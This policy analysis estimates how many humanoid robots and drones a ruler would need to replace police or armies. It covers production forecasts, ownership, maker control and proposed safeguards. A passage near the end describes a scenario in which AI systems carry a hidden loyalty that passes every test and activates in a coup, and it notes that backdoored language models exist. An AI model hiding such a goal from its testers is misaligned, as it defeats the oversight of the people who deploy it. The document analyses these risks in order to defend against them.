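The table below applies these calculations to the four countries. In each cell, the first number assumes a machine does as much work per hour as a person, and the second assumes it does a quarter as much. Both assume 50% availability. The table counts police and internal troops together, which gives China 3.6 million, including auxiliaries and using the lower estimate for its armed police.

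The last column covers a more modest plan, in which the ruler trusts only a tenth of the police and internal troops and wants enough machines to triple the force that this tenth can keep on the street in an emergency. In the United States, a loyal tenth would be about 75,000 people. On 12-hour shifts they could keep 37,500 on duty, so machines would have to do the work of another 75,000 people on duty. At full parity that takes 150,000 machines, because half of them are unavailable at any moment.

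| Country | Replace all police and internal troops, ordinary week | The same, emergency of several days | Replace the whole army at war | Triple a loyal tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 292,000 to 1.2 million | 752,000 to 3 million | 450,000 to 1.8 million | 150,000 to 600,000 |
| China | 1.4 to 5.6 million | 3.6 to 14.4 million | 965,000 to 3.9 million | 720,000 to 2.9 million |
| Russia | 497,000 to 2 million | 1.3 to 5.1 million | 1.5 to 6 million (all services) | 256,000 to 1 million |
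| Singapore | 3,900 to 15,500 | 10,000 to 40,000 | 40,000 to 160,000 | 2,000 to 8,000 |

These figures are for machines that can do a police officer's or soldier's whole job, even if slowly, so FPV drones would count hardly at all toward the numbers in the police columns.

Estimates of how many machines the United States would need run from 150,000 to 3 million, a factor of 20. A factor of four arises because nobody has measured what share of a person's work a machine can do in an hour. The remaining factor of five depends on the ruler's goal, which is largely a political choice. Replacing everybody in a long emergency takes five times as many machines as tripling the strength of a loyal tenth of the force.

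If a ruler in the United States trusted just 1% of the police, or 7,500 people, the fleet would have to grow only from 150,000 to about 218,000 machines at full parity to keep the same total force on the street. Finding enough trusted people to run it would be harder. With one staff member for every ten machines, the larger fleet would need nearly 22,000 people, about three times as many as the ruler trusts. The 7,500 loyal officers would be enough only if each could look after about 29 machines and did nothing else.

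Population size makes an even bigger difference. The world makes about 64,000 humanoids a year. If today's humanoids could do police work, three weeks of that output would be enough to do what Singapore's regular police do in an ordinary week. Replacing the American police would take more than four years of output, and replacing China's police and internal troops about 22 years, even if none of the machines wore out. A small rich state could therefore buy enough machines of a given ability long before a large state could, although it would probably have to import them all.

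## What the forecasts say, and how past forecasts fared

Humanoid robot output is growing quickly, so how soon it could match the size of a large police force depends mostly on how long that growth lasts.

Two of the forecasters are investment banks, which earn money from the companies they write about. *Humanoid Robot* (Du and Isayama, 2024), which sets out Goldman Sachs' forecast, carries a notice that the bank seeks business from such companies and may have a conflict of interest. When Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China in June 2026, it also raised its target price for shares in Leaderdrive, a maker of precision robot parts (The Next Web, *Morgan Stanley doubles its China robot forecast again*, 2026).

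The other forecasters are research firms, which sell reports and advice rather than shares. They include TrendForce, whose forecast appears in I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026), and Interact Analysis, which published *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026). Omdia published one forecast in *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) and gave Chan a very different one two years later.

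| Date | Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | 2030 | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Goldman Sachs | world shipments | | over 250,000 | 1.4 million in 2035 |
| July 2024 | Omdia | world shipments | | 38,000 | over 10,000 by 2027 |
| January 2026 | Morgan Stanley | sales in China | 28,000 | 262,000 | 2.6 million in 2035 |
| April 2026 | TrendForce | Chinese output | up 94% | | |
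| April 2026 | IDC | world shipments, including wheeled robots | | over 510,000 | |
| May 2026 | Interact Analysis | world shipments | | | over 700,000 in 2035 |
| June 2026 | Omdia | world shipments of "advanced robots" | | | over 1 million a year by the early 2030s |
| June 2026 | Morgan Stanley | China, external sales only | 50,000 | 446,000 | |
| August 2026 | Smart Analytics Global (SAG) | world shipments | 60,000 | 500,000 | |
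| August 2026 | Counterpoint | world shipments | over 50,000 | | |

Most forecasts made in 2026 for 2030 are close to half a million, but they are less independent than they look, because all the forecasters watched the same boom. Morgan Stanley's revision shows how much a forecast depends on its starting point. The bank raised its forecast for 2026 by 79% and its forecast for 2030 by 70%, so the annual growth it expects between those years barely changed, from about 75% to 73%.

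Views were much further apart in early 2024. Goldman's optimistic case had shipments reaching a million by 2031, and its pessimistic case had mass production of advanced models delayed by two years. Du and Isayama noted that some investors expected 200 million robots eventually, while others thought humanoids would never work.

### Forecasts for the whole industry

Research firms' forecasts for humanoid robots have mostly been too low. Omdia expected 10,000 robots by 2027, but its own count for 2025 was already higher. It expected 38,000 for 2030, but Counterpoint counted more than that in the first nine months of 2026. Part of the error was a low starting point, since Omdia's forecast growth of 83% a year implies about 1,000 robots in 2024, while IDC's figures, reported by CGTN (2026), imply nearly 3,000.

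Goldman's forecast for 2025 was somewhat too high, but much closer than Omdia's. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA's GR00T is a major breakthrough in humanoid robots* (2024) gives the bank's forecasts as 3,500 robots for 2024 and 20,000 for 2025. Later counts for 2025 ranged from 13,000 to 18,000.

Chinese customers bought about 19,000 robots in the first half of 2026, by IDC's count, already more than the 14,000 that Morgan Stanley first forecast for the whole year. The current forecasts for 2026 are harder to judge. Counterpoint's requires only 12,000 more robots in the fourth quarter, fewer than makers shipped in the third. SAG's requires 41,000 in the second half, more than twice the number SAG counted in the first. If fourth-quarter shipments only match the third quarter's and Chinese customers keep buying 78% of the robots, they will buy about 42,000 in 2026, fewer than the 50,000 that Morgan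 Stanley now expects.

Forecasts of how humanoid robots would be used have fared worse than forecasts of how many there would be. The Macao Government Information Bureau cites a Counterpoint prediction that cumulative installations would pass 100,000 by 2027, with logistics, manufacturing and car-making accounting for 72% of each year's robots. The total should pass 100,000 by about mid-2027 even if shipments stop growing, but manufacturing and logistics accounted for only 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026.

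### Tesla's targets and Ukraine's million

Tesla has repeatedly missed its targets for Optimus. In a January 2025 earnings call, transcribed in Steiner's *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (2025), Musk said Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 robots that year. He doubted that Tesla would reach that number but was confident of several thousand. After that he hoped to increase output tenfold each year, or perhaps fivefold. A year later he admitted that Tesla was not using Optimus in its factories "in a material way", according to Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026).

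The table also draws on Fortune (2026), a review of the industry by Aichi Prefecture's Shanghai Industrial Information Center (2026), and Lambert (2026), *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 robots working in Tesla's factories by 2025 | none doing useful work in January 2026 |
| about 10,000 built in 2025, or at least several thousand | about 800 by Counterpoint's estimate; Electrek found no evidence of even hundreds |
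| "high production" in 2026, with robots for other companies | deliveries to other companies now due around the end of 2027 |
| 100,000 robots in 2026 | early production only by October, with no output figure |
| start of production before the end of 2026 | met by October 2026 |

Tesla has installed most of a California production line designed to make a million robots a year, but Musk expects to need at least another year to reach that rate. The robot's hands, durability and AI still need work. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy, so its next large batch may be for training. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reports a long-term plan to make ten million a year in Texas.

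On 19 December 2023, Zelensky promised that Ukraine would make a million FPV drones in 2024 (President of Ukraine, *We support the production of UAVs for the army*, 2023). The title of Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine is actually capable of producing million FPV drones in 2024* (2023) suggests that some people doubted him. But Zgurets, in *Ukraine should focus not on 1 but on 2 million FPV drones* (2023), thought the target should be two million. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones of all kinds in 2024, so it almost certainly beat Zelensky's target.

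Zelensky's promise was also easier to keep because Ukraine was already making drones in large numbers, while Tesla had no comparable production to expand. Ukraine made more than 50,000 FPV drones that December, according to The Nation (2023). A million a year is about 83,000 a month, so the factories had to increase output by only about two-thirds. Ukrainska Pravda's sources said that one existing plant could make 500,000 a year and that companies were building more lines of the same size.

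Workshops build FPV drones mostly from parts already on sale. But Tesla's Optimus robot has about 10,000 parts, and Musk said in 2025 that the company had found no existing motor, actuator or sensor that would work in it. He later argued that production grows more slowly the more new parts and steps a product has. By that reasoning, Tesla's targets for Optimus should have been much lower.

Ukraine's drone makers also had a buyer with money and an urgent need. The government was starting to sign contracts for 2024 when it announced the target, and soldiers could use even a crude drone immediately. Tesla was the main customer for its own robots and had little use for one that worked more slowly than its staff.

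Some Chinese companies have met their targets for humanoid robots. AgiBot aimed for more than 10,000 in 2026 and had shipped about 14,300 by the end of September. Unitree aimed for 10,000 to 20,000 and had shipped about 11,200. But most of these went to laboratories, shows and data centres, where a robot doesn't have to match a worker. UBTECH, which sells mainly to factories, had shipped only about 4,100 against a target of 10,000. A police force would want robots that can do useful work, so Tesla's and UBTECH's difficulties are a better guide to how soon it could get them than the industry's total shipments.

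### If the boom continued

SAG counted 5,100 humanoids in the first half of 2025 and 19,100 a year later, according to GDN Online (2026), an increase of about 3.75 times. If shipments reach 60,000 in 2026 and keep growing at that rate, makers will ship

*60,000 × 3.75⁴ ≈ 12 million robots in 2030*

SAG itself forecasts 500,000, which requires growth of about 70% a year. The two figures start from the same number but differ by a factor of 24. IDC found even faster growth, 432% in the first half of 2026, but it also forecasts only about half a million for 2030.

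Ukraine's drone industry gives some idea of how long such growth can last. Its output rose 2.75 times in 2024 and about 1.8 times in 2025, and was planned to rise 1.75 times in 2026. Growth slowed even though the country was at war and the government wanted more drones. A civilian industry with a more complicated product is unlikely to keep growing 3.75 times a year until 2030. Growth of 70% a year seems more realistic, though still fast.

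Weak demand may be the first thing to slow growth. Interact Analysis attributes current orders to small deployments, subsidies and partnerships, and doesn't expect a commercial turning point until 2032. Many Chinese orders in 2025 came from state companies, according to Morgan Stanley figures cited by Chan. Factories already have robot arms for many repetitive jobs. The Next Web reports that only a minority of buyers are satisfied with their humanoids. Unitree's revenue grew by 56% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times, far more slowly than worldwide robot shipments.

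**Reliability** affects demand because owners won't reorder machines that keep breaking. Musk said in October that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus wouldn't wear out after a month of use. An AgiBot executive said most humanoids run for two to three hours per charge. TechRepublic reports that SAG also sees problems with training data, accurate handling and safety. Interact Analysis says the industry still lacks safety standards and suitable insurance.

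Parts could become scarce even if buyers want the robots. Du and Isayama identified the planetary roller screws in some robot limbs as a bottleneck. Each screw took an hour or more to make, and Chinese companies bought 95% of the equipment from abroad. Assuming ten screws per robot and grinding machines that each run 5,000 hours a year, making 500,000 robots a year at an hour per screw would take about 1,000 machines, and making 12 million would take about 24,000. Cheaper designs may use fewer screws, and newer machines may cut them faster.

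Funding could run out before the robots become useful. In 2025, the Chinese government warned of a bubble. Morgan Stanley expects too much competition soon and possibly too many factories later, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). Tesla nearly doubled its combined spending on research and investment while its net profit fell by 43% in the third quarter of 2026.

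A government that wanted robots for its police could remove two of these limits by guaranteeing orders and lending money to the factories. The published forecasts assume ordinary buyers, so they could be too low if a large state placed emergency orders. Such orders would do less to increase the supply of grinding machines, and they wouldn't solve the technical problems with the robots' hands.

### Learning curves and prices

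Greater output tends to make a product cheaper. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern in 1936. Each time total output since the start of production doubles, the cost of a unit falls by roughly the same percentage, which economists call the learning rate:

*new cost = old cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)*

At a learning rate of 20%, a drone that costs $1,000 when a factory has made 10,000 will cost $800 after 20,000 and $640 after 40,000. Cost falls quickly in a young industry because the total number made can double several times in a year.

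Ukrainian drones fit this pattern well. OSW's figures imply that the average value of a drone fell by about 35% in 2024, while cumulative output since 2023 rose from 0.8 million to 3 million. Output therefore doubled nearly twice, and the value fell by about 20% with each doubling. But the statistics may have missed many home workshops, which would exaggerate the fall.

The American Drone Dominance Program aims to cut the price per drone from $5,000 to $3,000 as its total orders grow from 30,000 drones to 200,000 or 300,000. The price would have to fall by 14% to 17% each time total orders double, which is a reasonable learning rate given Ukraine's experience. In the second round, the price stayed at about $5,000 even though total orders had almost tripled. The requirement for non-Chinese motors and batteries may have cancelled the savings.

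Humanoid prices are harder to interpret because the robots have changed. Unitree's average price fell by about 72% from 2023 to 2025, according to the Aichi centre. Its total sales doubled at least 3.75 times over that period, which gives a learning rate of 29% at most. Much of the fall probably came from selling more of the medium-sized G1 and fewer of the full-size H1. Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) found that the manufacturing cost of humanoids had fallen by 40% in a year, compared with the 15% to 20% Goldman had expected. Makers had built very few robots by then, so cheaper components and better designs explain the fall better than experience on the assembly line.

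Morgan Stanley's long-term price forecast looks cautious. The bank expects the average price to fall from $46,000 in 2025 to $21,000 in 2050, when it thinks a billion humanoids will be in use. Total output would have to double nearly 16 times, so the price would fall by only about 5% with each doubling (the learning rate). In an earlier analysis, reported in Shenzhen Daily's *SZ robotics firm makes Morgan Stanley’s ‘Humanoid 100’ list*, the bank expected prices to fall by 8% a year. If that continued until 2050, a robot would cost less than $6,000. The bank may expect buyers to choose better robots as costs fall, which would keep the average price higher.

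The starting price is uncertain too. IDC put 2025 revenue at $440 million for about 18,000 robots, or roughly $24,000 each, which is only a little above the price Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2050. From there, growth of 70% a year would bring the average price in 2030 to about $18,000 at a 5% learning rate, or $7,000 at 20%.

A large government could afford 272,000 robots even at $24,000 each, for a total of about $6.6 billion. The same number of full-size robots would cost $30 billion at UBTECH's 2025 price of about $112,000 each, so the type of robot affects the cost more than the exact learning rate does. Neither total includes the cost of keeping the fleet running.

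Whether 12 million robots in 2030 is possible also depends on the learning rate, the percentage by which a robot's cost falls each time total output doubles. By then, total output would have doubled more than nine times. At a 5% learning rate, buyers would have to spend about $180 billion that year, more than six times the $28 billion market that Morgan Stanley forecasts. At 20%, they would have to spend only about $34 billion, but the average robot would cost less than $3,000, which seems very low for a machine with 30 powered joints unless most of the robots were very small.

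### When the fleets could exist

The table below estimates when the world could have enough humanoids to replace 700,000 police officers, which would take an estimated 272,000 robots if their ability is high or 1.09 million if it is low. It assumes shipments of 16,000 in 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and a four-year working life for every robot. The fleet at the end of a year is therefore that year's shipments plus those of the previous three years.

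| Growth after 2026 | Shipments in 2030 | Fleet of 272,000 | Fleet of 1.09 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 31% a year | 180,000 | early 2029 | late 2033 |
| Forecast, 70% a year | 500,000 | mid-2028 | start of 2031 |
| Trend, 3.75 times a year | 12 million | late 2027 | late 2028 |

The slow rate is the growth rate needed for shipments to rise from 60,000 in 2026 to the 700,000 that Interact Analysis forecasts for 2035. The firm expects growth to pick up only in 2032, so the early dates in that row are probably too soon.

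Service life matters less in a fast-growing fleet than in a mature one, because most of the robots are new. If robots lasted only two years, the fleet would reach the larger size about six months later at forecast growth and a year and a half later at slow growth. Goldman assumed a five-year life, which would make some of the dates slightly earlier.

These totals count robots worldwide, not those held by any one government. If only half the robots were large enough for police work, each date would be later by the time the fleet takes to double, which is about six months on the trend, 16 months at forecast growth and two and a half years at slow growth. A government that controlled a tenth of the world's robots would have 272,000 in mid-2029 on the trend, late 2032 at forecast growth and early 2037 at slow growth. The robots might not be able to do the work by any of these dates.

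### Plans for drones

The largest drone target came from Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, who said in November 2025 that Ukraine could make up to 20 million drones in 2026 if its partners paid for them (The Gaze, *Ukraine Targets Production of 20 Million Drones in 2026, Sybiha Says*, 2025). That would have been five times the 2025 output. At the average 2024 contract price, the drones would have cost about $34 billion, roughly twice what the procurement agency was on course to spend on drones in 2026. Sybiha was asking for money, so his figure is better understood as a claim about capacity than as a forecast.

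The defence ministry's plan for 2026 is 7 million drones. Output would pass 20 million in 2028 if it kept growing by 75% a year, or reach it in about 2030 at 30% a year. At 20 million a year, the army would have about 1.6 million drones on hand if it used each one within 30 days of delivery.

Russia's plan for 2027, as Zelensky described it, has a budget but no number of drones. The $12 billion would cover both jet-powered drones and loitering munitions, which can circle before they strike. Only the price of the jet drone's engine is known, but if each drone cost $100,000 to $200,000, the whole budget would buy 60,000 to 120,000 of them. Ukrainian military sources put output at about 2,000 a month in September 2026, or 24,000 a year. Growth of 31% would raise that to about 31,000 in 2027, and growth of 70% to 41,000. To reach the low estimate of 60,000, Russia would have to produce 2.5 times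 its September 2026 rate.

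## Who commands the machines

The fleets in the earlier estimates would help a ruler only if one government controlled all the machines. Most are now spread among many owners. Ukraine's brigades choose and fly most of the country's FPV drones. Laboratories, rental firms, shops and theme parks own most humanoids, and Chinese makers sell nearly a fifth of theirs abroad. Airbus, for example, has bought UBTECH's Walker S2, according to Shenzhen Government Online. National output therefore overstates how many machines one ruler could use, often by a lot.

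### Estimating one ruler's share

One way to estimate the share is to go through the owners in turn and add up the results:

*machines a ruler could use = machines owned × share the ruler could obtain × share that would then work for the ruler*

Procurement notices, company accounts and customs records help to estimate how many machines each owner has. The share of these that a ruler could obtain depends on law and politics, since a police chief may hand over robots that a private firm would hide. The share of the obtained machines that the ruler could use depends on who controls the software and whether the ruler has people who can run them. The table shows the calculation for a country that has made 125,000 humanoids. All the numbers are invented.

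| Owner | Machines | Share obtained | Share that would work | Machines usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2,000 | 95% | 90% | 1,710 |
| Other state bodies and state companies | 30,000 | 50% | 30% | 4,500 |
| Private companies | 50,000 | 20% | 20% | 2,000 |
| Households | 18,000 | 5% | 10% | 90 |
| Foreign buyers | 25,000 | none | none | 0 |
| Total | 125,000 | | | 8,300 |

The ruler could use about one robot in 15. Counting only police purchases would miss almost four-fifths of those usable robots, which come from other owners.

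Headlines about robot contracts can mislead readers about who owns the robots. In November 2025 UBTECH announced a $37 million contract for humanoids that might guide travellers and manage crowds at border crossings. The Star's *Humanoid robots to guide crowds at border crossings* (2025) reports that the buyer was a robot testing centre near the Vietnamese border, and that the project was a trial that also covered logistics and factory patrols. The money would buy about 330 robots at UBTECH's average price for that year. A month earlier, a data collection and testing centre in Guangxi, the region on that border, had placed a 126 million yuan order, enough for about 170 more, according to TechNode's *UBTECH's Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025). Neither contract shows that the border service owns any robots.

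China Economic Review's *China targets 10,000 commercially deployed humanoid robots by end-2026* describes an order for local governments and state companies to test humanoids in manufacturing, logistics, retail and healthcare. If state companies buy most of the 10,000 robots targeted, the Chinese government will own thousands of humanoids that no police force ordered. Using them as guards would still require new software and somebody to supervise them.

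The person with legal command of military drones may not have practical control of them. The president of Ukraine is commander-in-chief of every brigade, but the brigades store the drones themselves. The Unmanned Systems Forces, which have a single commander, make about 35% of the hits. If they also held 35% of the 700,000 FPV drones in the earlier estimate, that commander would have about 245,000. A president who gave an illegal order would need many brigade commanders to agree to use the other 455,000.

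### Robots with the Chinese police

The best-documented police robots in China are 15 wheeled humanoids that direct traffic in Hangzhou. They are 1.88 metres tall and unarmed. When a rider has no helmet or stops over the line, the robot asks the rider to correct it. After three reminders, the system sends the evidence to a police centre, according to People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026).

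AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) calls the project a pilot, but the robots have worked at real junctions since May, which is close to regular use. Their maker, SUPCON, had nearly 50 in about eight cities by August and expected almost 200 by the end of the year. If Chinese customers buy about 42,000 humanoids in 2026, as third-quarter sales suggest, those 200 would be about 0.5% of the total. Police may have made other purchases that went unreported, but only large ones would raise that share much.

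The Hangzhou figures also offer rare evidence of availability. People's Daily reports that the squad worked 647.7 hours in its first eight weeks. This seems more likely to be the time the squad was on duty than the total for all 15 robots, which would mean that each worked less than an hour a day. Time on duty would come to nearly 12 hours a day, which fits SUPCON's account of robots that work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control. That schedule would give an availability of 46%, close to the 50% in the fleet estimates, but it doesn't show how many of the 15 robots were working at once.

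SUPCON claims that the robots cut helmetless riding and stop-line violations by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify this, and the Hangzhou police did not answer its questions. Even if the claim is right, it concerns people who mostly comply with polite requests from a machine. The traffic police can monitor and dispatch the robots from one central platform, so central command already exists on a very small scale.

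Other police robots have mostly appeared at events. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*, describes a different model that joined a patrol team around a sports centre on race day. Xinhua's *Police dog meets its robot teammates* (2026) is a short video about a humanoid and a robot dog patrolling beside a police dog in Pu'er, in the southwest. It doesn't mention how long the patrol lasted or whether the police own the machines. Zhao (2026), in *Robotic dog plays officer*, reports that exhibitors at a police technology fair in September showed drones that take off and land on their own and a robot dog that detects toxic gas.

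*Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (Feng, 2026) describes an exhibited robot dog with a launcher that can net a suspect from five to ten metres away. Under the company's procedure, the dog identifies the target, a person fires the launcher by remote control, and officers deal with the suspect on the spot. The robot makes the work safer for those officers, but the arrest still depends on them, and they could refuse to go.

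Robot trials often end without adoption. New York's police put a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023 and withdrew it within months. Repeat orders, a maintenance budget and permanent staff would be better signs of lasting use than a first deployment.

### Military humanoids

A Reuters review by Baptista in September 2026 of more than 100 procurement notices, patents, studies and other records found that China's defence establishment was speeding up research and planning for the wartime use of humanoid robots. Two days after a robot sports contest in Beijing, the army's newspaper called for laboratories to move their technology to military training grounds faster. But the review found no armed humanoid in an operational army unit, according to Humanoid Guide's *China accelerates research into military humanoid robots*, which adds that current models use a lot of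 energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

The state aircraft company AVIC told Feng that two or three of its humanoids could load a missile onto a plane, a job that takes four to six people. AVIC says each robot can handle 15 kilograms, so three could lift 45 kilograms, about half the weight of an American Sidewinder, one of the lighter air-to-air missiles. They would presumably need a hoist, and it isn't clear whether the comparison with human crews allows for one.

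Jamestown Foundation's *New Military-Civil Fusion Body for PRC Robotics Ecosystem* reports that China's national committee for humanoid standards includes people from organisations under the People's Armed Police, the country's internal security force. It predicts that the standards will suit policing and military logistics as well as civilian work. The prediction is plausible, although the only member it names from these organisations works on natural disasters. Common standards would make it easier to move civilian robots into police service, which would raise the last share in the formula.

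American military humanoids are also at the trial stage. Foundation, a San Francisco company that builds humanoids for war, has research contracts with the armed forces and sent two of its Phantom robots to Ukraine for tests in early 2026. Two robots are enough to test whether the design survives mud and jamming, but too few to noticeably increase the size of a force.

### The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command

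The American military has gone further in bringing its drones under one organisation. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The armed forces have 11 such top-level commands, each responsible for a region or a task, and last created one in 2019, according to Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

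The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) is based on a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. Its targets are a nominee for commander by 7 January and initial operations by 1 October 2027. Owen West, who previously directed the office behind the Drone Dominance Program, leads the preparations. Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation doesn't arrive.

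It is still unclear how much force the commander would direct. The command's approved mission is mainly to build and sustain unmanned systems with industry, and Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", such as powers to buy equipment. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component command. A headquarters that buys drones and trains crews for other commanders can't necessarily order those drones to attack. But shared software and a single supply chain would make it technically easier for one office to update, ground or redirect the whole fleet. The Pentagon and Congress have yet to settle whether it would have the legal authority to do so.

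### What makers can do after a sale

A maker might be able to switch off a machine it has sold, change its behaviour with a software update, or operate it directly. Switching it off is easiest because the machine only has to stop. In 2022 Russian troops stole harvesters from a farm equipment dealer in occupied Melitopol, but found that somebody had locked them remotely. To operate thousands of robots in a hostile city, a maker would need working connections, suitable software, supervisors, and access to other people's buildings to charge the robots.

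On a call with investors in October 2025, Elon Musk said that a software update would turn millions of Teslas already on the road into self-driving cars. He also raised the idea of using the computers in parked cars as one enormous AI system. Both ideas depend on Tesla being able to change or use a car long after selling it.

The call is better known for Musk's phrase "robot army", which he used five times. AlphaStreet's *Tesla Inc (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) shows that he was discussing his votes as a shareholder, though the phrase on its own sounds like a plan to command the robots. He worried that Tesla's other owners could oust him once he had built the robots, and he wanted "not control, but a strong influence". That meant a voting share in the mid-20s per cent, low enough that shareholders could still fire him if he went insane. He was also asking them to approve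 a pay package worth up to $1 trillion, as Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) reports. They approved it two weeks later.

Musk's worry makes sense only if running Tesla brings some influence over the robots it makes, though nobody in the transcript claims that Tesla could direct robots its customers own. The influence that comes with running Tesla would be much greater if the company kept the robots and sold their labour by the hour, because it would then own them as well as make them.

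A ruler would need the cooperation of only a few companies to gain access to most new humanoids. AgiBot and Unitree shipped about two-thirds of those sold worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. If both kept the ability to update their robots, a government could pressure two companies instead of thousands of owners. In 2025 security researchers reported an undocumented remote-access service in one of Unitree's robot dogs. Unitree described it as a security flaw. The case shows that a maker may be able to access a machine without the buyer knowing, though it doesn't show that Unitree meant to use the service.

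Owners can resist a maker's control by disconnecting a robot, refusing updates or replacing the software, much as Ukrainian soldiers did with DJI's drones. An army is far more likely to do this than a household. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, so the companies cannot see how officials use their systems. Makers may therefore have the least control over government machines, which matter most for a seizure of power.

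A machine with a hidden loyalty would need no connection to its maker, so defences that cut that connection would not stop it. In a scenario Forethought describes, the head of an AI company has its systems build a secret allegiance into their successors, which pass it on until it reaches military robots. The robots pass every test and obey the army until the coup. Researchers have trained language models that hide a goal until a trigger appears, so the basic idea works in software. Nobody has publicly shown that such a loyalty can survive the many steps between a language model and a robot fleet.

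### Drones in the hands of rebels

The opposing argument is that cheap machines help the governed at least as much as the government. A rebel group can't buy fighter jets, but it can buy farm drones and fit them with bombs. At the average contract price in 2024, Ukraine could buy about 66 drones for the cost of one UBTECH humanoid.

Myanmar offers good evidence for this view. After the army seized power in 2021, resistance groups with no air force converted commercial drones and built their own in workshops. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies used large numbers of them to bomb outposts in northern Shan State, and many garrisons surrendered or fled. By August 2024 the rebels had taken the regional military headquarters in Lashio, the first to fall. Drones were not the only reason for these gains. The rebels also had artillery and thousands of experienced fighters, and China did little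 to stop the offensive at first.

Syria's government fell even faster. In late November 2024 rebels led by Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from Idlib with a drone unit of their own, took Aleppo within days and reached Damascus on 8 December. Their drones struck commanders and vehicles well behind the front. This probably sped up the collapse, but there were deeper causes. Most of the army, mainly badly paid conscripts, hardly fought, and the government's Russian and Iranian allies were busy elsewhere.

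However, a state can outspend rebels once it takes the threat seriously. Myanmar's army bought drones and jammers of its own and kept bombing rebel towns from the air. It also benefited when China closed border crossings and pressured the rebels. The army regained Lashio in April 2025 through Chinese mediation and retook several other towns that year. A state can also restrict imports of motors and batteries, which rebels usually have to smuggle.

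Yet Myanmar's army also began conscription in February 2024, so its superior aircraft and jammers had not removed its need for soldiers, even against opponents with far less money. Jamming and interceptors also have limits. Ukraine has far better defences than Myanmar, but by the earlier estimate it stops only around a tenth of the small drones that Russia uses.

In both wars, armed groups held territory next to a foreign border. This makes the wars weak evidence about a capital city, where protesters have no workshops or safe rear area and a drone attack would give the government an excuse to shoot. The wars do show that rebels with drones can make territory hard for a government to hold, which would raise the losses of any robot garrison. But Assad lost in Syria largely because his soldiers stopped fighting for him, and a ruler with obedient machines would not have had that weakness.

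### Which safeguards exist

Most proposals to stop one person from commanding too many machines come from researchers in democracies, and few are law. The table covers the United States, where the debate is most advanced.

| Safeguard | Already in force | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful-use rules inside machines | a Pentagon directive on human judgement in the use of autonomous weapons | a law requiring government AI to refuse illegal orders |
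| Split command | ordinary chains of command, designed for people | a cap on the autonomous force one person can direct; approval by several people |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | no legal requirement | checks of AI models, their training data and the code used to train them |
| Reporting of fleets | yearly reports to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons; California's rules for police equipment | logs of all government AI use, kept as federal records |

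**Lawful-use rules** are currently weakly protected because, as Forethought points out, the Pentagon could withdraw its directive at any time. An executive order requires government AI to be truth-seeking and politically neutral, but that wouldn't stop a robot from obeying an illegal order. The proposed law is hard to write because somebody would have to decide which laws a machine must follow and how sure it must be that an order breaks them. Robots would be useless in a war if they refused orders too readily, but they might never refuse if they deferred to the president's lawyers.

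**Split command** could mean requiring two or more officials to approve certain uses of force. Another version is geofencing, in which software keeps a weapon out of places such as the country's own cities. Either could fail if one office controls the software updates. Buying from several suppliers would limit the damage from a hidden loyalty. With four equal suppliers, a corrupt one would control a quarter of the fleet. But Davidson argues that a loyal tenth could be enough if the other machines stood idle, so the other three suppliers' machines would have to be able to resist and actually do so.

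The planned American command could make this harder by concentrating purchases and software. But the Pentagon has to consult Congress about the new powers by the end of 2026, and legislators could attach limits on domestic use. They could also set such limits in the annual defence bill.

Audits could miss a loyalty that designers have hidden well in an AI system, because nobody has a reliable test for one. Inspectors would need access to the training process, and a company leader who planted the loyalty would have a strong motive to obstruct them. The European Union's AI Act wouldn't help much, because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

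**Reporting** is the easiest safeguard to introduce. A 2021 California law requires police forces to get approval from elected officials for drones, ground robots and other military-style equipment, and to publish each year how many they have. Similar rules for national fleets would supply the first number in the ownership formula, but would not show who controls the software. The yearly reports on autonomous weapons go to Congress, which can keep them from the public.

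Forethought designed its safeguards for democracies and admits that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. In a country where the ruler already controls the courts and legislature, outsiders would have to rely for evidence on procurement notices, shipments of parts and sightings of the machines on the street.
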